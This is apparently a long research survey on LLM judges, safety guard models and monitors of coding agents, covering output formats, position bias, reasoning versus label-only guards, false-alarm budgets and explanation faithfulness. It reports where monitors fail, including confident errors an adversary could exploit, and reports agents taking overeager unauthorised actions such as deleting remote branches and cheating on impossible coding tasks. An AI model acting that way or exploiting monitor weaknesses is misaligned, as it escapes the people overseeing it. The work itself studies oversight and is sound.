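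The team replaced the benchmarks' parsers with a judge, also GPT-5.4. The judge had to fill in a JSON object with the answer it found in the model's reply, then "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", then a one-sentence justification. It therefore gave its verdict before justifying it, but after the useful step of extracting the answer. In one reply, Llama 3.3 named the right type of flaw, contradicted itself several times and never settled on an answer. The judge recorded "NONE", whereas a parser looking for the right code would have found it.

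Ten models each answered 48,662 questions, which took 486,620 grading calls. At least 99.99% of the judge's replies were valid JSON, for both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Valid JSON can still contain a wrong verdict, but people agreed with all 80 decisions in a random sample, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 99.6% of the 437,508 decisions it regraded. The judge was right on 113 of 120 decisions chosen because the answer was hard to extract. This is good evidence that a strong judge can grade accurately in a fixed format when it has a reference answer and only has to find the model's answer and compare the two.

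Unreadable replies can also determine which judges researchers test. Biskupski and Kleber required valid JSON in at least 90% of replies before they measured accuracy, which cut their list from 37 models to 30. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets or put stray spaces in field names, so they made the parser more tolerant to avoid losing a leading model so early. That was sensible, but it made Gemini's place in the comparison depend partly on its reputation.

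### Verdicts that change between runs

Perfect extraction doesn't make a judge repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran each judge ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. It then counted how often two runs disagreed. If a judge picks A in $a$ of ten runs and B in the others, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is

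$$\frac{a(10-a)}{45}.$$

A split of nine to one gives 20%, and a split of seven to three gives 47%.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on an average of 4.9% of comparisons. Most of the disagreement came from close calls. The verdict ever changed on only 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with itself only 0.13% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 5.2% of the time on Arena-Hard and 9.7% on AlpacaEval, another set of user requests.

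The schema probably didn't cause this, since Gemini's runs disagreed 6% to 8% of the time in the free-text pilot, although on fewer comparisons. The study did not disable caching, which can return a stored reply instead of a new one, so the true rates may be higher. Caching might also explain some of Haiku's steadiness.

Much of the noise averages out on a leaderboard. Every model that beat the baseline overall did so in all ten runs, though models with similar scores sometimes swapped places. Averaging helps a monitor less, because software may act on each of its verdicts separately.

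Run-to-run variance also matters for experiments on format. If 5% of Gemini's verdicts change when a developer switches from prose to JSON, the format may have had no effect, because about as many would have changed if the developer had run the same prompt twice. Even more verdicts change between runs when the judge's output is sampled at random. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that answer.

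### Reading a verdict from the first token

Taking whichever label is likelier as the judge's first token gives a verdict with little compute, because the judge doesn't have to write anything. A mask that permits only the labels has the same effect. With either method, the forced choice may be meaningless if the judge would otherwise have begun an explanation.

In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested how this affects measurements of position bias. Their judges, all without thinking mode, were Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The judges compared 620 pairs of answers from JudgeBench and 419 from LLMBar, which tests whether answers follow instructions. Each judge received each pair in both orders, with a prompt that ended "Answer with exactly one character".

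The forced readout took the more likely of the two labels at the first token, even if the judge would have written something else. The generated readout let the judge write up to 500 tokens and searched the text for a phrase such as "the answer is X". If there was none, the judge tried again with up to 1,500 tokens. A verdict "flips" if the judge picks a different answer when the order of the answers changes.

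The table gives eight of the ten conditions. The last column shows a mixed readout, which used the first token if it was a label and the generated verdict otherwise.

| Judge and benchmark | Labels | Began with a label in both orders | Flips, forced readout | Flips, mixed readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LLMBar | X/Y | 100.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
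| Phi-3.5-mini, JudgeBench | X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, JudgeBench | X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, JudgeBench | X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

Whether a judge begins with a label depends on the model, the task and the labels. Qwen3-8B always began with a label on LLMBar, but on JudgeBench it did so for half of the pairs when the labels were X and Y, and for two thirds when they were 1 and 2. Developers therefore can't assume that a rate measured with one prompt will hold for another.

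Across the five conditions with Qwen3 judges on JudgeBench, there were 924 pairs on which a judge would not have begun with a label in both orders. The forced readout flipped on 829 of them (89.7%). The generated readout flipped on 439 (47.5%), about the rate expected from choosing at random in each order. The judges were therefore undecided on these pairs, and the forced readout made them look heavily biased.

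With two labels and no ties, a flip means that the judge picked the same position both times. In 827 of the 829 flips, that was the first position. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a judge about to discuss two answers would usually start with the first, so that answer's label becomes more likely even though the judge has no preference yet.

### Why the error misleads auditors more than users

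Accuracy hardly changed. The two readouts differed by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions, and by 6.7 points at most. To see how flips can nearly double without affecting accuracy, consider a judge that sees every pair in both orders. When it flips, it picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other, so that pair contributes an accuracy of exactly one half. If $f$ is the share of pairs that flip and $q$ is the accuracy on the rest, then

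$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{f}{2} + (1-f)\,q.$$

If the judge is only guessing, $q$ is also one half and accuracy is 50% whatever the value of $f$. This is roughly what happened on the undecided pairs, where both readouts were near chance. An auditor who used the forced readout to measure position bias would have overestimated it by 42 points on those pairs, even though accuracy differed little between the readouts.

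This is only partly reassuring, because the same rise in flips would have cut accuracy from 66% to 53% if reasoning had let the judge reach good verdicts on the undecided pairs, with $q$ at 0.8. Berriche and colleagues also found large differences between extraction methods on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% when it generated its answers and 59.2% when software compared the probabilities of the options. Gemma 4 scored 45.7% with generated answers and 86.6% with probabilities, so generated answers aren't always the better measure, at least when a simple parser has to read them.

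Users are also less safe if they always show the answers in the same order. If a developer put a baseline model's answer first in every comparison, a forced readout would award nearly all the undecided pairs to the baseline, and every other model would look worse than it is. *Pinned and Still Unstable* used a fixed order in its main experiment, with the reference answer always first, although its judges explained their choices before giving a verdict.

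A judge that begins with a label may still end with a different verdict. Villuri and colleagues compared the first token with the final verdict on 300 such pairs for each of four judges. Among the replies they could parse, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 5.5%, Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, Qwen3-8B in 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B in none. Typically, the judge opened with "X" and then reasoned its way to Y. Phi-3.5-mini looked safe for a forced readout because it almost always began with a label, yet it changed its verdict about as often as any judge tested.

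The main result is based on Qwen3 alone, because Phi-3.5-mini had only 18 undecided pairs and Llama-3.1-8B had one, too few to analyse. All the judges were small, and the team could not test leading commercial models because their services do not provide the necessary probabilities. The parser could also miss verdicts in the generated text, and 88 replies still had no verdict after the second attempt.

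Villuri and colleagues found no published measurement of position bias that used the forced readout, so they are warning about a practice rather than correcting a known error. But first-token readouts are in use, and AlpacaEval 2.0 computes its main win rate from the probabilities of a single token. Before relying on such a number, a developer can check how often the judge would have begun its answer with a label, which takes one computation per prompt and no human annotation.

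### Preferences that the verdict leaves out

A judge's final verdict may also leave out information that the model has already computed. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for such information in the activations of 50 open judges. Activations are the numbers that a model's layers pass to one another while it processes a text. For each judge, they left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations which answer people preferred.

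The largest gap between the verdicts and the probes was on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one. The judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders, compared with 84.6% for the probes. Some of the probes' accuracy could come from surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the team removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, about 18 points above the 50.7% scored by probes trained on shuffled labels.

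The gap was much smaller on most other benchmarks. The second column of this table shows how well a classifier could predict the human label from length alone.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
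| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Probes helped most where length strongly predicted the label, and hardly at all on JudgeBench, where the judge has to find the correct answer. They also gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. So the activations are more useful when a bias towards length or position has overridden the judgment, but they don't generally contain a better judgment than the verdict expresses.

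The comparison also favours the probes, because each was trained on human labels from the benchmark it was tested on, while the judge had to follow a general prompt. The judges' verdicts came from the label probabilities in a single pass, much like the forced readout, so the result doesn't show how well the judges would have done with reasoning. Before fine-tuning, only 0.3% of replies from one judge with 24 billion parameters were in the expected format, which suggests that it would not naturally have written a verdict.

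Mukherjee and Sitaram note that a probe shows what someone can decode from a model, which may differ from what the model used. They tested the causes of verdicts separately by changing activations while the judge ran. Disabling the few components most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. Removing the direction in the activations that carried length bias eliminated that bias but didn't bring the verdicts closer to human preferences, so correcting a known bias doesn't always recover the better judgment.

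*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* gives more direct evidence that the output format can distort a judgment. The five open models it examined used some of the same components for ratings and labels in the middle and later layers, but different ones to produce the output. In Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 attention heads examined for one task served both formats, nine served only ratings and five only labels.

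The same model rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't flatly contradict each other, since 3 is the midpoint of the scale, but they show how a lukewarm judgment can become a firm and wrong verdict when the model can answer only yes or no. In Gemma-3-12B, disabling the shared components also lowered scores on some knowledge tests more than disabling randomly chosen components did, so the shared components in that model seem to be used for more than judging.

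### When "tie" or "cannot tell" is missing

If a verdict format has no option for a tie, the software records a preference even when the judge has none. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) gave five judges 1,000 comparisons in which a tie was the right verdict. With two structured prompts that allowed them to select neither answer, the judges did so in 71% to 94% of cases. With a baseline prompt that lacked this option, the judge Gemma chose one side 540 times and the other 460, an imbalance that chance alone would rarely produce. On a leaderboard, that would look like a small but real difference in quality. The structured prompts also differed from the baseline in other ways, so the tie option may not account for the whole change.

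Forced choices also hide ambiguity in the human labels that researchers use to test judges. Many questions, such as whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, have more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare forced choice, where a person picks one option, with response sets, where a person picks every option that seems reasonable.

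Suppose 100 people consider whether each of two comments is toxic, and those who find both "yes" and "no" reasonable split evenly when they have to choose.

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 yes, 40 no |
| Second comment | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 yes, 40 no |

The forced choices are identical for the two comments, although 40 people reject "yes" for the first and everyone accepts it for the second, so no analysis of those choices can recover the difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that this loss occurs even if people make no mistakes, unless the options include one for every set of answers that a person might find reasonable. Adding "maybe" for people who accept both answers would be enough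 here.

Forcing people to pick one answer can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. People who are torn might tend to pick "no" where a judge tends to pick "yes". The judge would then seem to disagree with them, even if both would have rated the item as ambiguous. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen for its agreement with forced choices could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen with response sets. The usual loss may be much smaller.

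Ties can also be misleading when software infers them from scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers separately from 0 to 100. On 3,662 pairs, the two scores were equal although one answer was better according to the reference labels. When GPT-5 compared the same pairs directly, with a tie allowed, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy. So most of those ties came from coarse scores, not a lack of preference, which is also why the mean readout can help.

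Some evidence suggests that judges abstain sensibly when given the option. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) added an "Equal" option to comparisons of summaries. Pairs that judges called equal in both presentation orders were more alike, on average, than pairs for which they chose a winner. The effect was modest and varied between judges.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges could answer "N/A" if a criterion did not apply. One criterion was how well a chatbot recovered from errors, which presumably can't be scored if it made none. One judge gave "N/A" more probability when more of the five human raters had chosen it (rank correlation 0.62 over 25 conversations). Other judges mostly abstained on the same items. The version of the task that asked for a score had no "N/A" option, so judges had to give a number for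 these conversations too.

"Tie" and "cannot tell" should be separate options when they would lead to different actions. A tie means two answers are about equally good, while "cannot tell" means the judge lacks the evidence to decide. A monitor that can answer only "safe" or "harmful" has to label an incomplete log as one or the other, and the operator never learns that the log was incomplete.

Developers who leave out "cannot tell" may not be able to recover it later by sending a person every verdict with a narrow margin between the labels' probabilities. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that this margin was worse than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The benchmark is designed to make judges confidently wrong, so the margin should work better on ordinary cases, but an adversary trying to get past a monitor would look for such confident errors.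 The probes' confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones much better, but using it requires access to the model's activations and a set of human labels.

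## Safety classifiers and monitors with reasoning removed

A chat service may run a guard model on every message, so its developers have a strong reason to want one-word answers. Most of the experiments so far used general-purpose models and turned their reasoning on or off with a prompt or a setting. But guard models are trained for a single job, and one trained only on labels might learn to classify well without reasoning. The fairest test is a same-base comparison, which keeps the base model the same and removes only the reasoning.

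### One guard trained twice

Na made such a comparison with the training data of GuardReasoner, an earlier guard that reasons before its verdict. Each of the 127,465 examples has a written chain of reasoning and three labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses and whether the response is harmful. Na trained one copy of Llama-3.2-1B to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. Both used the same data, optimiser and schedule, and Na repeated each run with three random seeds.

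The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) with recall $R$ (the share of items deserving a flag that get one):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table gives the average F1 over the three tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning, then labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
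| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | not possible | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference of 0.07 points is smaller than the variation between seeds. T5 scored 7 points lower with reasoning, but Na treats this only as supporting evidence. T5 always continued from correct text in training but had to continue from its own text in use, so early mistakes may have led to further mistakes.

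LeanGuard, the guard that Na released, is an encoder built on ModernBERT. It reads the whole input in one pass and scores each label without generating text, using about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. It had the highest score in the table, but this may be partly because ModernBERT is a newer model with newer pretraining. Its result shows that a small guard can be good enough without reasoning, but the evidence about what reasoning adds comes from the Llama row.

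The null result applies to one short round of training. GuardReasoner's full training has another stage, and its released model of the same size scored 82.05, 0.63 points above the labels-only Llama. The 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 82.50. Na concludes that reasoning doesn't help at that size either, but the paper reports no labels-only version of the larger model, so this part of the conclusion depends on comparing that model with other kinds of guard.

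Na also tested how wrong training labels affect LeanGuard. Its score fell by only about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels that Na corrupted, and was still 80.56 with 30% corrupted. Na did not train a reasoning guard on the same corrupted labels, so we can't tell which kind is more robust to them.

### Does the verdict come before the reasoning?

To find out why reasoning made no difference, Na sampled new chains of reasoning for the same inputs. The majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of the inputs. Na also trained a probe to read the verdict from the guard's activations at the end of its reasoning, then applied it to activations near the beginning. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both points. Na interprets these results to mean that the guard decides first and then writes a justification.

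Neither test settles whether the guard needs its reasoning. A person who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper five times will usually get the same answer each time, but still needs the working. The probe's average could also stay flat if individual cases moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. The better evidence is that the labels-only Llama did just as well, so a guard could learn to do without the reasoning on these tests, whatever the reasoning did.

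Another explanation, from Na, is that the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to improve scores. Several results fit this. LeanGuard read only the first 512 tokens and still matched the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, because most test items are short or show the harm early. A quarter of the training data was enough for a score of 81.43. Na expects reasoning to help where a policy has several steps, where rules interact or where the guard has to look something up.

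The two explanations are compatible, since easy tests may be why a guard doesn't need to reason. Either way, the result supports removing reasoning from a chat filter with a fixed policy, but it is weak evidence about a monitor that has to follow a file through a long log.

### When the policy changes

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of NVIDIA found that reasoning helped more when a guard had to apply an unfamiliar policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts and responses with harm labels. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, was given the correct labels and generated the reasoning for the training examples. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 1.

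| How the guard trained and answered | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning, about 300 tokens | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence of reasoning, about 15 tokens | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Trained on both, answering without reasoning | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Trained on both, answering with reasoning | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, full reasoning added less than a point, which is close to Na's result. On custom policies it added about three points, nearly all from the CoSA benchmark, where the score rose from 0.818 to 0.882. CoSA has policies that contradict what the guard learned, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. On the other benchmark, DynaGuardrail, whose policies overlap more with the training data, the score rose from 0.871 to 0.876.

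This makes sense if a trained guard recognises familiar kinds of harm almost at once. A policy exception then adds a step, because the guard has to detect that the usual answer no longer applies. One sentence of reasoning produced only part of the gain.

The guard trained on both kinds of example did better than the labels-only guard even when it answered without reasoning, so some of the benefit must have come from training on the reasoning rather than from writing it out when answering. The smaller model may have learned things about harm from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that it did not learn from the labels alone.

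Sreedhar and colleagues also found that a guard trained on 5,000 examples with reasoning did as well as one trained on the full dataset, with an F1 of 0.842 on the standard tests. Even 500 examples gave 0.828 when the model went through them 50 times. This could matter a lot to a developer who has a new policy and few labels. But their main results include no labels-only guard trained on the same 5,000 examples, so the small set may have been enough because the dataset is repetitive. Na's result with a quarter of the GuardReasoner data suggests that labels alone can also work well with much less data.

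Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a similar division of labour between a fast mode that gives a label directly and a slow mode that goes through the policy rule by rule. The paper argues that long reasoning adds little on routine cases and helps most when the rules change. Its main result for changing rules is a rise in accuracy from 64.65% to 74.15%. This compares an ordinary model with the trained guard in slow mode, so it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of training.

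The guard in *SingGuard* gives a quick label before it reasons, and that label can bias the reasoning towards the same verdict. To reduce this bias, the team left the label's token out of the update when they trained the longer answers with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has released guards that read a developer's policy and reason about it before labeling a text. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested them on several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the guard got every policy right. The two guards scored 46.3% and 43.6%, while the models they were trained from scored 32.5% and 32.1%. All four models can reason, so the gain shows the value of training a model to apply policies. The guards have three settings for reasoning effort, but the report gives results for each setting only on a general-knowledge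 exam, not on classification.

According to the same report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a guard model that reasons from the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends reasoning when a risk is changing quickly, when labels are scarce or when the distinctions are too subtle for a small classifier. For some risks, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a reasoning model then reviews. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computation.

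### Latency and images

How much reasoning slows a guard depends on the measure used. Sreedhar and colleagues' labels-only guard took an average of 0.019 seconds per item on eight processors. Full reasoning increased that time by 170.7%, to about 0.05 seconds, and a single sentence of reasoning increased it by 34.9%. The software handled many items at once, so these figures are closer to the computing time per item than to the time a user would wait for a result.

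Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed single verdicts on one processor. A 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard wrote about 238 tokens and took 10.12 seconds. ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that reads text and images but generates no text, took 68 milliseconds.

At that speed, a guard can recheck a chatbot's answer after every sentence. ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through. At the same threshold, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which is too many for most products, so a real service would have to use a stricter threshold and catch fewer harmful answers.

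ResponseGuard was slightly more accurate than the reasoning guard on harmful responses, with an F1 of 77.31 against 76.56. It was less accurate on harmful requests, at 75.91 against 78.71, and most of that gap came from images. It trailed by about a point on text requests but by 5.4 and 4.1 points on two sets of images. Its precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, so it flagged too many harmless images.

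Na suspects that the component that turns images into numbers is at fault, rather than the lack of reasoning, but did not retrain it to test this. One piece of evidence is that the reasoning guard gave the image only 6% of its attention when it produced its verdict, though the image made up 47% of the input. This is hard to interpret because the guard might already have written down what the picture showed. New chains of reasoning also changed 7.8% of its verdicts on images, compared with 2.5% on text.

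The two guards have different starting models, sizes and training objectives, any of which could explain a difference of a few points. The comparison is good evidence about speed, but only suggestive about what reasoning adds for images.

### A fixed budget for false alarms

F1 and accuracy usually describe a guard at its default threshold. An operator often has to start from the number of false alarms people can review and ask how much harm the monitor catches within that limit.

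Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 actions a day from 0 to 100, and 100 of the actions are harmful. The operator allows a false-positive rate of 1%, so the monitor may flag up to 999 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Monitor A reasons first and always ends up certain. It scores 90 of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones at 100, and everything else at 0. Monitor B answers without reasoning first, and its scores are spread out. At a threshold of 50, it catches 85 harmful actions and flags 4% of the harmless ones.

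| | Monitor A, clustered scores | Monitor B, spread scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a test set that is half harmful | 94% | 90.5% |
| Harmful actions caught at the default threshold | 90 | 85 |
| False alarms at the default threshold | 1,998 | 3,996 |
| Harmful actions caught with 999 false alarms | 45, by picking at random | 60 |

Monitor A looks better on the test set, but no useful threshold keeps its false alarms within the budget. A threshold of 100 gives twice as many false alarms as the operator can accept, and anything higher flags nothing. The operator could review a random half of the flagged actions, which would include about 45 of the harmful ones. With Monitor B, the operator can raise the threshold until only 999 harmless actions remain above it. If 60 harmful actions also remain, Monitor B catches a third more than the operator would find by reviewing half of Monitor A's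 flags.

These numbers are invented, but the measured differences are even larger. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained Llama-3-8B on the GuardReasoner data and compared its verdicts with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally raised accuracy across the models they tested. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the Llama-3-8B model caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. The gap narrowed at higher false-positive rates.

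The team got a score in each mode by adding the opening of a JSON object and reading the probabilities of the two labels that could come next. Those labels had nearly all the probability, so this method mostly avoids the problem that arises when a label is forced from a judge that would otherwise begin an explanation.

The scores cluster because reasoning narrows them, as it does in other judges. This is harmful here because wrong verdicts end up as certain as right ones. Chegini and colleagues measured the probability of "unsafe" after each token of reasoning, and for one harmless message it rose from 9% to 99%. False alarms showed the same rise on average. Some rise is expected, since a case counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends up high, but the lower recall doesn't depend on that selection.

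Na found a similar gap at the same false-positive rate, with 44.8% recall for LeanGuard and 10.1% for a reasoning guard. The two guards have different designs, so Chegini and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better. In the ResponseGuard study, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1. ResponseGuard's more varied scores let it abstain on the half of the cases it was least sure about, which cut its error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%.

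A developer might try to solve the problem by adding a confidence field to the schema. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to state its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared its answers with the probabilities of its labels.

| Source of the score | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

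All four figures are at a false-positive rate of 1%. On several test sets, the stated confidence detected nothing. It ranked items in much the same order as the probabilities, but probably took too few distinct values for the team to set a precise threshold.

An instruction to answer "unsafe" only with at least 90% certainty worked better. On one test set, it raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Overall, the model still did better at this false-positive rate without reasoning.

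Reasoning can help under a strict false-positive budget when the monitor's ordinary verdicts already come close to meeting it. In another of the team's tasks, models checked whether answers agreed with a source document. On questions about Covid, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its ordinary verdicts with reasoning had a false-positive rate of only 2.4%, so the threshold didn't have to move far. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%.

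### Monitors of agents

An agent's log can contain hundreds of steps, and whether a step is harmful may depend on something the user wrote much earlier. In theory, reasoning should matter more for judging these logs than for judging chat messages. There is little direct evidence on this, and neither of the same-base comparisons above tested a guard on agents' actions.

Comparisons between agent guards don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because each guard tends to use its own answer format and the guards also differ in too many other ways. *AgentDoG* (2026) has a prompt that lets a guard print only "safe" or "unsafe". *RePolicy* (2026) tested the AgentDoG guard with a one-word answer, a later version of it with an analysis before the verdict, and ShieldGemma by the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

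How an experimenter divides the log also affects the verdict. *AgentDoG* tested safety guards by splitting each log into turns and calling the whole log unsafe if the guard flagged any exchange between user and agent. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless exchanges, independently each time, it would flag a harmless log of 50 exchanges with probability $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. It could also miss a leak that no single exchange reveals, however long it reasoned about each one.

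The closest thing to a direct test comes from a product monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions before they run, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first answers yes or no in a single token. If it would block the action, it processes the same input again and reasons before giving a final verdict.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
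|---|---|---|---|
| One-token filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. Adding reasoning cut false alarms by about 95% but let more harmful actions through. On the day with 100,000 actions, if the harmful ones were like the 52 real cases, the filter alone would catch about 93 and raise about 8,500 false alarms. With reasoning, the monitor would catch 83 and raise 400 false alarms, well within the budget.

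That seems to favor reasoning much more than the results on chat messages do, but the two stages also have different instructions. The filter's prompt tells it to "err on the side of blocking", while the later prompt asks for careful reasoning. Much of the change could come from that difference in caution. To isolate the effect of reasoning, we would need to know how many dangerous actions the filter would catch if it also blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones, and the published results don't show this. With 52 real cases, the rise from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six actions.

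In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history. Reasoning can lead a monitor to find such excuses as well as to reject them. The monitor never sees the agent's messages, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

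There is also some evidence that monitors do better when they reason more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of whether a monitor can predict facts about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on an impossible coding task. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, that a weak monitor watching a strong agent did better when it had more computation for reasoning. The improvement was steeper when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. This supports letting monitors of agents reason, although it doesn't show how much worse a monitor would do if it gave only a verdict.

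Monitors that read only the agent's reasoning clearly outperformed monitors that read only its actions and final answers. A developer with a weak monitor might therefore gain more by showing it the agent's reasoning than by letting it write more reasoning of its own, at least if the agent isn't trying to mislead the monitor.

Guan and colleagues measured this with the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate, because F1 changes with how common the behaviour is. A monitor that is right about 99% of harmful actions and 99% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.99 on a test set that is half harmful. On the day with 100 harmful actions, the same monitor catches 99 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so its F1 is about 0.17. The product is 0.98 in both cases, which makes it the fairer way to compare monitors. But it doesn't show that only 9% of the alarms on that day are real, so an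 operator still needs to count false alarms separately.

An agent monitor's decisions can also be unstable. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, gave seven judges the same evidence in different orders and asked them to approve, block or refer 98 proposed actions. Six of the judges changed their decisions on between 17% and 91% of the actions, and the seventh changed its decisions on 7%. Differences of that size could easily hide the effect of reasoning, so experiments that compare a reasoning monitor with a verdict-only one should show both the same evidence in several orders.

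## Tests of whether explanations reflect the verdict

When a monitor blocks the wrong action, an auditor can read the explanation in its reasoning field. The explanation can help the auditor judge whether the verdict was right as long as it contains claims the auditor can check. But to show why the monitor went wrong and whether it will do so again, the explanation must also be faithful to what determined the verdict, which is much harder to test.

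### Agreement, correctness and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Agreement with the verdict and correctness about the case are also easy to mistake for faithfulness. The table shows how an explanation can have some of these properties without the others, using the judge that compared two answers about February 1900 and chose B, the answer with 28 days.

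| What the judge wrote | What determined the verdict | Agrees with verdict | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B, because 400 does not divide 1900." | The divisibility rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "B, because 400 does not divide 1900." | B came second | Yes | Yes | No |
| "B, because 4 does not divide 1900." | That mistaken calculation | Yes | No | Yes |
| "A, because 4 divides 1900." | B came second | No | No | No |

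The same sentence can be a faithful explanation in one case and an unfaithful one in another, so readers cannot tell which it is from the text alone. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness. They also reject comparison with correct labels, because a judge can faithfully explain a mistake. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions but would not show how the model decided.

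The easiest property to test is whether the explanation agrees with the verdict. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model that writes rationales for auditors, has another model predict the safety label from each rationale. But the rationale and the verdict can agree and both be wrong, as in one failure the paper describes, where the rationale supports the guard's incorrect label of "unharmful".

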